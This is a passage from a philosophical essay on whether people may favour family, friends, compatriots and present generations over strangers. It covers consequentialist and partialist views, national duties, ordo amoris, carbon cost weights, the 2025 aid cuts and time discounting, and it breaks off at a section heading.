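In some settings, favouring a friend or relative is wrong however close the relationship. A manager should not hire her brother over a better candidate, and a judge should not give his son a lighter sentence. One explanation is that the manager and the judge still have special reasons to help their relatives, but duties of fairness outweigh those reasons. If so, a large enough benefit to the son could justify a lenient sentence, which seems wrong.

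Davis (2021), in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, offers a different explanation, which is that some relationships give us reasons only in particular contexts or for particular goods. Being someone's colleague, for example, may give you a reason to swap shifts with them but not to offer them a kidney. Parenthood has a much wider scope, but it can still have limits. The judge has a special reason to pay for his son's lawyer and visit him in prison, but no special reason to shorten his sentence. The judge passes sentence on behalf of the public, whereas Dave is free to give or refuse his own help.

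Partiality can affect beliefs as well as actions. Stroud observes that we work harder to explain away evidence against a friend than evidence against a stranger, and are less likely to conclude that the friend behaved badly. She and Keller think this is part of being a good friend. If so, a judge who is a good friend of the defendant is badly placed to assess the evidence, even if he tries to be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, according to research on implicit bias, people who believe they are acting impartially may be deceiving themselves. This is a good reason for judges and managers to let somebody else make decisions about their friends.

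## Impartial justifications for partial conduct

Even if relationships give us no basic reason to favour anyone, an impartial judge might want parents to put their own children first, provided that children in general do better that way. Sidgwick argued that utilitarianism, carefully applied, supports most of the duties to family and friends that people already accept. Several mechanisms could make this true, and they justify different kinds of partiality.

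### How partiality could do more good

People usually know more about how to help those close to them. A mother knows which foods her son can't eat and what he is afraid of, so an hour she spends on him is less likely to be wasted than an hour she spends on a stranger. If an hour of her help has a 90% chance of giving her son 10 units of wellbeing and a 60% chance of giving a stranger 12, its expected value is 9 units for her son and 7.2 for the stranger. This argument is stronger for time than for money, since a charity can hire people who know what distant strangers need.

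Close relationships may also be good in themselves. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, treats friendship as valuable for its own sake, and Hooker thinks personal relationships make a life better in ways that go beyond pleasure. They need some partiality, because someone who gave every free evening to whoever needed it most would soon have no friends. But as Brink (2001) points out in *Impartiality and Associative Duties*, valuing friendship in this way gives you no reason to put your own friend ahead of a stranger's friend. If you could save two friendships between other people by neglecting one of your own, the value of friendship would favour neglecting yours.

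Human motivation is limited too. Sidgwick thought that if we suppressed our natural affections, little would remain to counter selfishness, and wider benevolence would have little to grow from. Hooker adds that we would have to stamp out partiality again in every generation, because each would be born with the same strong tendency towards it. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an online essay defending utilitarianism, argues that even if we could become purely impartial without becoming depressed or exhausted, doing so might make things worse, because young children need adults who care about them in particular.

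Finally, children benefit when particular adults are responsible for them. Hare thought that if mothers cared equally for every child in the world, children would get less care than they do now, because responsibility spread so widely would hardly motivate anyone. Robert Goodin describes special duties as general duties that we have distributed among particular people. This does not excuse parents who ignore orphans or refugees, who may have nobody to look after them.

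### Acts, dispositions and rules

These benefits come mostly from a general way of living, and a particular choice may not produce them. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, therefore distinguish what makes an act right from how people should make decisions. *Consequentialism* (2020) explains that the theory is primarily a standard of rightness, and that people need not use it to make everyday decisions.

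Hare's version has two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, we follow fairly simple principles, such as "look after your children", which have become habits. At the critical level, we work out the consequences with everyone's preferences counting equally, and use the results to choose which principles to live by and to settle conflicts between them. Hare's archangel would need only the critical level. People are short of time and information, and easily persuade themselves that what they want is best for everyone, so they usually do better at the intuitive level.

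Railton compares two husbands. John explains his devotion to his wife Anne by saying that people should help where they are especially well placed to, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else does. Railton thinks Anne might reasonably be hurt by this. Juan says he does things for his wife Linda because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his and Linda's, and that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out.

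Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to deciding what to do by calculating consequences. He usually acts for Linda's sake, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player who wins more often by thinking less about winning and more about the game.

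Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage. One week Linda seems depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, although he knows the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says Juan acts wrongly but may still have the best character available to him. Suppose a devoted Juan would pay for 20 wells in his lifetime and forgo 3 more to make trips like this. If a less devoted Juan would grow cynical and pay for only 15, the devoted character is better. If the less devoted Juan would instead pay for 25, and the good done by the extra wells outweighed the damage to his marriage, Railton's defence would fail. Railton claims only that devotion may do more good overall, and whether it does is a question of fact.

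Railton judges acts by their actual results. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, objects that people can't be guided by facts they don't have. Suppose a doctor can treat a skin complaint with a drug that will almost certainly bring partial relief. She also has two other drugs. One would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She ought to give the first drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better. Heydari Fard (2018) explains in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* that Jackson's rule is to maximise expected value, using the agent's own beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

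Jackson uses this rule to defend a limited circle of concern. We can better predict how our actions will affect a small group of people we know. Helping someone can also take years of effort, and we are more likely to keep it up for people we love. Jackson compares this to policing a football crowd. Officers may do better if each takes one section and gets to know the people in it than if they all roam wherever they seem most useful. An officer should still leave her section if a much more serious fight breaks out in the next one.

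Hooker evaluates rules by the good we could expect if people generally accepted them, and evaluates acts by those rules. One plausible rule is to spend your own time and money on family and friends when a stranger would gain about as much. Choosing rules impartially requires equal concern for everyone, as well as not favouring your own group. Hooker imagines someone who prefers rules that suit songwriters out of admiration, but who isn't a songwriter and doesn't know any. This person has no personal bias but doesn't show equal concern for everyone.

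The theories differ about Juan's trip because they evaluate different things.

| Theory | What it evaluates | Juan's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | Principles, by the effects of accepting them; acts, by critical thinking | Follows a good principle, but an archangel would pay for the well |
| Railton | Acts, by their actual results; dispositions, by their results over a lifetime | Wrong, but may come from the best available character |
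| Jackson | Acts, by their expected results | Wrong, because Juan knows that the well would do more good |
| Hooker | Rules, by the expected results of general acceptance; acts, by those rules | Right if the best rules let people favour a spouse this much |

Railton rejects rule consequentialism because following the best rules could be disastrous when other people don't accept them. Rule consequentialists usually reply that the best rules would include a rule to prevent disasters.

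### Parfit's two parents

Parfit (1979) argued in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* that partiality can also fail by its own standards. In one of his cases, you and I each have one child, and we can't communicate. Each of us can give our own child a benefit worth 3 units or the other's child a benefit worth 5.

| | You help your child | You help my child |
|---|---|---|
| I help my child | Mine gets 3, yours gets 3 | Mine gets 8, yours gets 0 |
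| I help your child | Mine gets 0, yours gets 8 | Mine gets 5, yours gets 5 |

Whatever you do, my child gets 3 more units if I help her. If I care only about her, I should help her, and by the same reasoning you should help yours. Each child then gets 3 units, when both could have had 5 if we had each helped the other's child. Parents who weighed the two children equally would each choose the larger benefit and avoid this result.

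Moderate partiality is enough to create the problem. If I give my child's gains *m* times the weight of your child's, I will help mine whenever 3 × *m* is greater than 5, or *m* is above about 1.67. A parent with a multiplier of 1.5 would avoid the problem in this case, but would face it if the benefits were 4 and 5.

Parfit calls such a theory directly collectively self-defeating, because when everyone successfully follows it, they all do worse at achieving the aims it gives them. An egoist in a similar position could reply that egoism is advice for individuals, not a code for a group. Defenders of common-sense morality would find this reply harder to give, because common-sense morality is supposed to be a code for everyone.

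Coordination solves many of these problems. If you and I could talk, we could promise to help each other's child, and common-sense morality already requires us to keep promises. Promises are less practical in large groups. Suppose 1,000 children attend a school, and driving a child there benefits that child by 3 units but harms each of the other 999 children by 0.01 units through danger and fumes. If every parent drives, each child gains 3 units and loses 9.99. The town can prevent this by closing the road to cars, even though the parents can't all exchange promises.

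Parfit suggests a small revision to common-sense morality for cases where no such arrangement exists. Under this revision, parents should put partiality aside when everyone would gain from cooperation and they expect enough others to cooperate. If I expect you to help only your own child, I may still help only mine. *The Special Obligations Objection* suggests that this revision is ad hoc if partiality is basic. But parents who want their children to do well have an obvious reason to accept it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, strongly disagrees with Parfit's claim that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". The revised version, at least, does not seem to fail in this way.

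Smith (2009), in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, describes critics' related worry about consequentialism, that if many of us tried to maximise the good, we would give up the projects that make our lives worth living and all be worse off. Railton can answer that his theory would then imply that we should not try. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity for failing to think like Kantians. Consequentialists would have good reason to start thinking that way, but this would not show that consequentialism was false.

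Parfit's case also has a limited scope, because it assumes that each parent can help the other's child. A family living on $700 a year can do little for a rich family's child, so rich parents lose nothing when both families put their own children first.

### How much this justifies in an unequal world

Global inequality is therefore a harder test. Suppose parents who earn $70,000 a year can spend $4,100 on either a skiing holiday for their daughter or mosquito nets. Spending that much on nets saves about one child's life on average, so the nets do roughly 2,000 times as much good as the holiday.

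The parents' better knowledge of their daughter can't close a gap of this size. The estimate for the nets would have to be 2,000 times too high for the two options to be equally good. The value of their relationship with her doesn't close the gap either, because the relationship depends much more on time and attention than on expensive holidays. Hooker points out that if he always chose to raise money for the poor rather than see his friends, each choice might do more good, but he would end up without friends. This is a reason to keep some evenings free, and perhaps to pay for some dinners and train tickets.

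Limits on motivation can justify spending more on oneself and one's family. Someone who earns $70,000 and gives away a tenth of it for forty years gives $280,000, while someone who gives half for five years and then stops from exhaustion gives $175,000. But this justifies keeping only what people need to carry on giving, and few parents would stop because their children had cheaper holidays. The division of responsibility justifies giving the daughter food, a home, schooling and care, which nobody else is likely to provide. It doesn't justify paying for her to ski, and it works badly for children whose parents can't afford to protect them from malaria.

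Railton accepts that his theory is demanding but thinks the demands depend on how bad the world is and how other people act. In a country with good public disaster relief, for example, amateurs who rushed to help would mostly get in the way. He expects that consequentialists should often support better institutions rather than try to save the world individually. That may be right, but the parents could also spend the $4,100 on political reform, so his point doesn't justify the holiday.

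Rule consequentialism may require less, because rules are evaluated by what would happen if people generally accepted them. If nearly all rich people gave, a modest amount from each might be enough. As with Murphy's fair shares, though, some children will die because most rich people don't give.

Some critics worry that if we assess rules impartially, we will start to neglect our own families. Hooker replies that hardly anyone gives their family too little consideration compared with strangers. People seem more likely to give their family too much, since parents who believe that favouring their children is justified only when it does more good overall will be tempted to exaggerate how often it does.

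### The wrong reason

Even if this approach recommended the right amount of partiality, it might still do so for the wrong reason, as Jeske objects. Smith imagines that Bloggs has $100 to give to either his child or a stranger. The stranger would buy something slightly more beneficial with it, and Bloggs believes that the consequences are otherwise the same. Like most parents, he gives the money to his child. If the only reason to favour her were that doing so usually has better results, he would have no reason to favour her here.

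According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the special duties that consequentialists can recognise are only derivatively special. They come from a general duty to do good, and they disappear whenever ignoring a friend would do more good. Consequentialists may reply that this objection confuses what justifies an act with what motivates it, since Juan acts out of love for Linda. Baron (1991) argues in *Impartiality and friendship* that many objections to impartiality fail to distinguish the levels at which it might apply. *The Alienation Objection* describes another reply, that concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian's motivation. This would allow John to care about Anne for her own sake, but it doesn't explain why he should care about her more than about a stranger.

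Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton has misidentified the problem, which they think lies in the conditions that govern Juan's relationship as well as in his motives. Juan would be prepared to end his marriage if he came to believe that it was morally indefensible. Railton answers that nearly all commitments are conditional. A man can love both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. Still, it seems to matter what the condition is. A woman who leaves her husband because he has become cruel is responding to him, whereas Juan might have to leave Linda because he could do more good elsewhere.

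Railton's theory also implies that good parents will sometimes act wrongly because they are good parents. If a mother saves her own child instead of five others, her act is wrong, but it comes from a love that she ought to have. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most people don't think friendship inevitably involves wrongdoing, even of a blameless kind. Railton replies that an act can fail to be right and still have merit, because "not right" means only that a better act was available. This makes the verdict less harsh, but it also implies that very little of what anyone does is right in this sense.

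Hooker can avoid the verdict in Bloggs's case. If the best rules tell parents to favour their own children when the benefits are about equal, Bloggs acts rightly even though the stranger would have gained slightly more. A partialist will still object that Bloggs has a reason to help his daughter because she is his daughter, whatever would happen if everyone accepted a rule. Hooker replies that if two theories fit our convictions about rules equally well, but only one justifies those rules impartially, that one is better. The partialist can answer that we also have convictions about *why* parents should look after their children, and that Hooker's theory fits those less well than partialism does.

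## Whether neighbours and compatriots come first

In Sidgwick's summary of common-sense morality, we owe special kindness to parents, spouses and children, then to friends, and also to neighbours and fellow-countrymen. Duties to the last two groups are harder to justify than the others. Singer thinks living next door to someone matters mainly because it gives you chances to become friends and exchange favours. If you barely speak to your neighbours, you may owe them only the help that only a neighbour can give, such as calling the police when someone breaks into their house while they are on holiday.

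Most compatriots never have those chances. An American has more than 300 million compatriots and will meet very few of them, so the intimacy and shared activity that seem to ground duties to friends are missing. Human nature also gives little support for favouring compatriots. Parents can hardly stop themselves favouring their children, but Singer doubts that most people feel much natural urge to help someone just because they share a nationality, except during wars and other national crises.

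States don't always treat their own citizens better than foreigners. In *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) points out that under international law a government may tax its citizens living abroad, but may not tax foreigners living abroad on what they earn there. It may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory, at the expense of citizens downstream, but not one that flows into another country. If citizenship simply made ordinary duties stronger, the duty not to harm citizens should also be stronger than the duty not to harm foreigners.

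One explanation for putting compatriots first is that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Goodin replies that such a club would have to admit guest workers who contribute more than they receive, and exclude citizens born with disabilities so severe that they will always receive more than they contribute. Countries often do neither, and few people would want them to exclude those citizens.

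### States as a division of general duties

Goodin instead takes the idea that special duties are general duties shared out among particular people and extends it to governments. Suppose hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. If they all dive in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's duty to the swimmer is the duty that everyone had, assigned to one person. Hospital patients likewise do better with their own doctor than with an equal fraction of every doctor's time. On this view, national boundaries match each person with a state responsible for them.

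For people who contribute little, this account gives better results than the club model, because a state that abandons its disabled citizens is neglecting the job it was assigned. It also covers people whose own state fails them. If a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, all the doctors in the hospital become responsible for that patient. Likewise, all states together become responsible for refugees and for people whose governments can't or won't protect them. A government may press the interests of its own citizens only on the presumption that everyone else has a competent protector too.

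However, this argument defends very little of the priority that rich countries give their citizens. A sensible hospital would not assign most of its patients to the doctors with the fewest drugs. Goodin accepts this, and concludes that in the present world it is "often-perhaps ordinarily-wrong" to put compatriots first. Singer goes further and argues that efficiency is a reason to send money abroad if $1,000 is three times the average annual income there and barely keeps a family for a month at home.

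Goodin thinks individuals should do much of this through politics, by pressing their governments to act. If they had to help directly, well-off Swedes, knowing that the welfare state would feed their children, might have to send all their own food to starving people elsewhere. But when a duty falls on all states together, each can easily leave it to the others. If some countries refuse to take refugees, Goodin's account doesn't settle whether the rest must take more than their fair share.

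### Shared coercive institutions

A second defence starts from Rawls, who held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, but did not apply this principle to the world as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) reports that early critics found this inconsistent, because Rawls thought it unfair for people's prospects to depend on the class they were born into, and country of birth is just as much a matter of luck. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge added that world trade is a scheme of cooperation like a national economy. Brian Barry doubted this, remarking that the spice trade did not unite East and West.

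Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel argue that the important difference between compatriots and foreigners is coercion. A state makes its residents pay taxes and obey its laws of property and contract, and those laws largely determine who ends up rich. Blake thinks the state must justify this power to everyone it coerces, including the poorest, and that it can do so only if it distributes wealth relatively equally. Foreigners are not subject to the same laws, so the state does not owe them the same justification.

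Nagel adds that the state imposes its rules in the name of the people who must obey them. Miklosi (2016) explains in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* that this is supposed to make citizens jointly responsible for the arbitrary inequalities the rules produce. No world government acts in everyone's name, so Nagel concludes that inequality between countries is not unjust, however large. He still thinks we have humanitarian duties to prevent people anywhere from starving or being murdered.

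Even if this argument succeeds, it gives little guidance on whom to help first. Suppose one American earns $70,000 a year, another earns $20,000, and a Congolese farmer earns $700. The poorer American may be entitled to ask their government to justify the gap between the two Americans' incomes, while the farmer is not. That doesn't mean the next $1,000 should go to the poorer American, because the farmer needs it more and could have a stronger claim to aid without having any claim to equality.

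The most common objection is that states coerce foreigners too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arash Abizadeh points to the force that states use to keep people out, while Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that no country can realistically refuse the rules of the World Trade Organization. Blake can reply that turning someone back at a border is a different kind of coercion from running the legal system they live under. Nagel can reply that border guards do not act in the name of the people they turn away. But Nagel's reply has the odd implication that a conqueror who rules by force and does not pretend to speak for his subjects would owe them less equality than a democracy owes its citizens.

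Miklosi argues that even if Nagel is right about collective responsibility, the standards of justice should apply to the state system as a whole and not to each state separately. This seems right at least insofar as a government's control of its territory depends on other governments respecting its borders. If citizens must answer for the effects of their own laws, it is hard to see why nobody has to answer for the effects of dividing the world into states.

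The defence also justifies only limited help for people whose state has collapsed. Nagel thinks they can appeal to humanity but not to justice. Rawls thought that well-ordered peoples must help "burdened" societies to establish decent institutions, after which the duty ends. Singer objects that this could take a very long time, during which people will die of hunger and easily preventable diseases.

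### The nation as a valuable community

David Miller defends partiality towards the nation rather than the state. For Miller, a nation is a community whose members believe they belong together, share a history and a public culture, and recognise obligations to one another. He argues that belonging to a nation is valuable in itself for many people, and that the relationship would be of a different kind if members owed each other nothing special. He also argues that people are more willing to pay for strangers' pensions and hospitals if they think of those strangers as their own people.

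Hurka bases national partiality on a shared history of doing good or suffering evil. On this view, Canadians who built a public health system together have some reason to favour one another, even though most of them have never met. But each contributed very little to any other person's care, so the bond between any two Canadians looks weak compared with that between friends who have helped each other for years.

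Racial partiality also poses a problem for this defence. Sidgwick reported that his contemporaries perhaps thought they owed more kindness to people of their own race, and Singer argues that if strong feelings don't justify racial partiality, similar feelings about fellow citizens don't justify national partiality. Miller can answer that a nation is a real community that need not involve injustice, while racial partiality has a history of domination. But many states contain several nations, and many citizens don't share the majority's culture. If the national community is what matters, a government might owe less to a citizen from a minority than to a member of the majority nation who lives abroad as a citizen of another state. Most people, though, think a government owes its citizens equal concern whatever their culture.

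Miller thinks that duties to foreigners sometimes outweigh national duties. He gives great weight to the duty not to violate foreigners' human rights, but less to the duty to step in when another government has failed its own people. Victims of failed states depend on that second duty. It seems harsh to give them less because somebody else should have helped, since they did not choose their government's failure, just as Goodin's patient did not choose the clerical error.

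Even if national partiality is justified, it may apply only in some settings. Davis, in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, imagines a plane crash on a remote island. The survivors come from many countries, and one of them can share out some scarce supplies. That survivor has a special reason to help a friend or sibling among the others. Davis thinks shared nationality gives no such reason, because the survivors' nationalities have nothing to do with how they came to be there.

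A small ship then arrives with room for only some of the survivors. Davis thinks that if it belongs to a country's navy, the crew has a reason to take their compatriots, because the navy is an institution that compatriots share. If it is a fishing boat whose crew happens to come from that country, Davis thinks they should choose on grounds such as medical need. Davis also thinks other people can make nationality relevant. If terrorists attack a resort because its guests come from a particular country, those guests then have reason to favour one another.

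These judgements are plausible, but they don't show that the nation is a valuable community. Goodin could say that the navy has been assigned responsibility for its country's citizens, and Blake could point out that the stranded citizens have had to pay for the navy through their taxes. If Davis is right about the fishing boat, however, people who give their own money to charity have little reason to prefer compatriots, even if their government has good reason to.

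### Open and closed impartiality

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen asks whose judgement should count, as well as how much weight to give outsiders' interests. With closed impartiality, only members of a given group take part in the judgement. Rawls's original position is closed when the people behind the veil of ignorance all belong to one society. They can't favour themselves, but they choose for their own group. With open impartiality, we also have to consider how things look to disinterested people elsewhere. Sen takes this idea from Adam Smith, who advised us to examine our conduct as an impartial spectator would, from some distance.

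Sen finds three faults in the closed procedure. It can neglect outsiders who will suffer from the group's decisions. It becomes incoherent when a decision affects who will be in the group, as population policy does, because we can't identify the people who should choose until the choice is made. And it can't correct a prejudice that everybody in the group shares. Smith's example was infanticide in ancient Greece, which even Plato and Aristotle accepted.

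Open impartiality does not by itself require equal weight for everyone. A spectator in another country might, for Goodin's reasons, approve of a world in which each government mainly looks after its own citizens. The test rules out defending a policy only with arguments that nobody outside the country could take seriously. The test is less definite than Rawls's procedure, since spectators from different places will disagree and Sen gives no formula for combining their views. He thinks we can still agree that some arrangements are worse than others without agreeing on the best one.

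### Ordo amoris

Christians have discussed the same problem for much longer, under the name *ordo amoris*, the order of love. Augustine used the phrase in *The City of God* to define virtue, but his main concern there was loving God above created things, not ranking people by how close they are to us. In *On Christian Doctrine*, he writes that we should love all people equally but, since we can't do good to everyone, we should look after those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closer to us. He compares this to choosing between two people who ask for something we can spare, when neither has the greater need or the closer tie. The only fair way to choose would be to draw lots, and he thinks we should treat the accident of who is near us as a kind of lot.

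Thomas Aquinas gives nearness more importance. In the *Summa Theologiae* he rejects the view that we should love everyone with equal affection and differ only in how much we do for them. Who comes first, though, depends on the kind of matter. Relatives have priority in matters of family and upbringing, fellow citizens in civic matters, and fellow soldiers on the battlefield, which is close to Davis's idea of limited scope. Aquinas also holds that we should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before our own father, if the father's need is less urgent. When one person is closer to us and another is worse off, he thinks no general rule can decide between them and we need good judgement.

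The idea became a political issue in January 2025, when the American vice president JD Vance, a Catholic, defended the administration's immigration policy on Fox News. He called it a Christian idea that you love your family, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and after that can turn to the rest of the world. When the British writer and former minister Rory Stewart criticised this, Vance told him to look up "ordo amoris" and asked whether anyone really thinks they have the same duties to a stranger thousands of miles away as to their own children.

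Few people think that, but the example supports putting children first, not compatriots. Aquinas agrees with Vance that, other things being equal, we should help those closest to us first. But he doesn't think strangers must wait until everyone nearer has been looked after. Vance's remarks don't settle how much a stranger's greater need would count.

Pope Francis answered in a letter criticising mass deportations, sent to the American bishops on 10 February 2025. He wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests", and that we find the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured stranger from another people. The parable is a strong reply to the claim that foreigners come last, but it helps less with choosing between people, because the Samaritan comes across only one injured man.

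The theologian Stephen Pope (2026), in *Revisiting the Ordo Amoris*, also criticises Vance's use of the idea, but he keeps the ordering. He thinks Christians must each work out a responsible order of love that suits their own history, abilities and social setting. He combines the tradition with the Catholic teaching that the world's goods are meant for everyone, and concludes that any Christian ordering today must give high priority to the very poor, both at home and abroad. His view is closer to Aquinas's than to a fixed set of circles, though it leaves much to individual judgement.

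### Counting carbon damage

Governments sometimes have to put a number on the weight they give to foreigners. The social cost of carbon is a dollar estimate of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to judge whether rules that cut emissions are worth their cost. Since a ton of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, most of the harm falls outside the United States. In 2010, a federal working group estimated the American share of the harm at between 7% and 23%.

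The Obama administration counted worldwide damage from emissions, and the first Trump administration switched to counting only domestic damage. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two estimates using the same 3% discount rate and 2018 dollars. It found that a ton emitted in 2020 cost about $50 counting global damage and about $7 counting only domestic damage. The difference of about $43 is damage to people elsewhere, so giving foreign damage a weight of *w* makes the cost 7 + 43*w* dollars a ton.

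| Weight on foreign damage | Cost per ton |
|---|---|
| 0 | $7 |
| 0.1 | $11 |
| 0.5 | $29 |
| 1 | $50 |

A rule that cuts emissions for $20 a ton passes if foreign damage gets more than about 0.3 times the weight of domestic damage. Someone could therefore count Americans three times as much as foreigners and still approve it. The domestic method is far more partial than this moderate view, because it gives foreigners no weight at all.

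Self-interest can also favour the global figure, in a way that resembles Parfit's problem of the two parents. If a cut that costs $30 saves each of ten countries $10, no country that counts only the damage to itself will make it, although all ten would gain if each made such a cut. But a government has a selfish reason to use the global figure only if doing so makes other countries more likely to cut their emissions.

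In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency raised its central global estimate to $190 a ton, partly because it used a lower discount rate. Even this figure doesn't satisfy the equal-weight axiom. The agency valued deaths according to each country's average income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income counted about a tenth as much as an American death. It also counted a dollar lost by a poor person the same as a dollar lost by a rich person, although the loss does more harm to the poor person.

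In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates and directed agencies back to guidance from 2003, which focuses on effects on American citizens and residents. In May, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage unless the law required it. Agencies that stop doing so leave out damage to Americans as well as to everyone else, which no argument for putting compatriots first can justify.

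### The 2025 aid cuts

The United States spent about $72 billion on foreign aid in fiscal year 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. This was 1.2% of federal spending, or a little over $200 per American. In January 2025 the new administration froze most aid, and in March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). He said the cancelled contracts had not served the country's core interests and had sometimes harmed them.

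Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, estimated in March 2025 that American aid had been saving about 3.3 million lives a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million. HIV programmes accounted for about half. Kenny and Sandefur combined spending in each area with published estimates of the cost of saving a life in that area. Their figure covers all American aid, some of which continued after the cuts.

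In *The Lancet*, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) instead compared death rates over two decades in countries that received different amounts of USAID money per person, then projected the effects of the cuts. They forecast about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five. Countries that received more aid may have differed in other ways that affected their death rates, so the estimate depends on how well the model adjusted for those differences. Fewer people will die than forecast if other donors or the countries' own governments replace some of the money. Rubio denied at a congressional hearing in May 2025 that the cuts had killed anyone. Both studies are model projections rather than counts of deaths, but it is hard to believe that cancelling HIV and malaria treatment on this scale killed no one.

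If we divide the whole $72 billion by 3.3 million lives and give no value to anything else the aid achieved, each life saved cost about $22,000. In 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one American death at $13.7 million when it assessed safety rules. By that standard, the aid was worth its cost unless a foreign life counts for less than about 1/600 of an American one. With Kenny and Sandefur's lowest estimate, the threshold is about 1/440.

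The comparison is rough, because people often benefit from the safety rules they pay for, while American taxpayers mostly don't benefit from treating malaria abroad. A taxpayer may also think governments shouldn't be generous with other people's money. But the three defences of partiality give little support to cuts like these. Miller and Nagel both accept duties to protect people abroad from the worst deprivation, and Goodin thinks other states must act when someone's own state can't. A defender of the cuts could use Goodin's account to argue that African governments should pay for their own clinics, but that is a reason to hand the programmes over gradually, not to stop paying before anyone else can take over.

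## Whether it matters when a person lives

The people who depend on American aid are alive now, but many of today's decisions will also affect people far in the future, which raises the question of how much they count. The simplest cases involve only people who will exist whatever we do, because choices that change who is born raise separate problems. Suppose a town can afford to repair only one of two dams. Without repairs, one will burst next year and drown a child, and the other will burst in a hundred years and drown a child who will live there whatever the town decides. If both children have equally much to lose, the equal-weight axiom implies that the two repairs are equally good.

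In Book IV of *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asks how far a utilitarian should consider future people when their interests conflict with those of living people. He answers that the time at which someone exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". He makes an exception only for uncertainty, since we know less about how our actions will affect later people and can't be sure there will be any.

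The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey took a similar view in a 1928 paper on how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount one generation's utility relative to another's (reported in Basu and Mitra 2007, *Possibility Theorems for Equitably Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams*), and he blamed the practice on weakness of imagination.

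### What a small yearly rate does

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Economists write it as a yearly rate δ, so a benefit *t* years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + δ)^*t*. Even a small rate greatly reduces the weight of benefits in the distant future. The table shows how many later lives would count as much as one life now.

| δ | In 100 years | In 500 years |
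|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,710 |
| 3% | 19 | 2.6 million |

At a rate of 3%, a king in 1526 should have saved one of his subjects rather than two million people alive today. Few people would defend that choice, but many economists recommend a positive δ for public policy. Part of the explanation is that other reasons to discount the future are easy to confuse with pure time preference.

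### The Ramsey formula

Governments usually discount money rather than wellbeing. The standard formula for the rate, which comes from Ramsey's paper, is

r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the lowest risk-free yearly return that would make it worth giving up some consumption now for more later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and η is roughly the percentage by which the benefit of an extra dollar falls when someone becomes 1% richer. Setting η to 1 assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income.

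Suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year, η is 1 and δ is zero. In a century people will be 7.2 times as rich, so an extra dollar will do as much for them as 14 cents would for us. Discounting the dollar for this reason is consistent with the equal-weight axiom, because the dollar produces a smaller benefit. If future people were going to be poorer than we are, *g* would be negative and a later dollar would count for more. A positive δ, by contrast, gives less weight to the benefit itself.

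The growth term can mislead when it uses an average. If the income of a Congolese family on $700 a year also grows by 2%, their descendants will have about $5,100 a year in a century. A dollar will then be worth about 14 times as much to them as it is now to someone on $70,000, but the formula values it at 14 cents. Tarsney (2017) argues in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* that discount rates are unhelpful and misleading for assessing climate policy, whether their defenders appeal to pure time preference or use time as a proxy for growth.

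Uncertainty about growth lowers the appropriate discount rate. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0% or 4% a year for the next century. If it is 0%, a dollar in a hundred years will be worth as much as a dollar now, and if it is 4%, it will be worth 2 cents. Its expected value is 51 cents, compared with 14 cents if growth were certain to be 2%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives a formula for the simpler case in which growth varies independently from year to year. It subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ² from the rate, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth. With η at 2 and σ at 4%, this lowers the rate by about half a percentage point.

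The risk of extinction is another reason to discount future benefits. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, there is a 61% chance that people will still exist in 500 years. We should then multiply the value of a benefit to people in 500 years by 0.61, just as we should value a one in ten chance of saving a life at a tenth of the value of saving it for certain. This does not mean that the people who do live then matter less.

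Other uncertainties don't fit a single yearly rate so well. A vaccine stockpile will probably be useless in a century, but buried radioactive waste may become more likely to leak as its containers age. Estimating each of these chances separately is better than assuming they all decline at the same rate.

### Stern and Nordhaus

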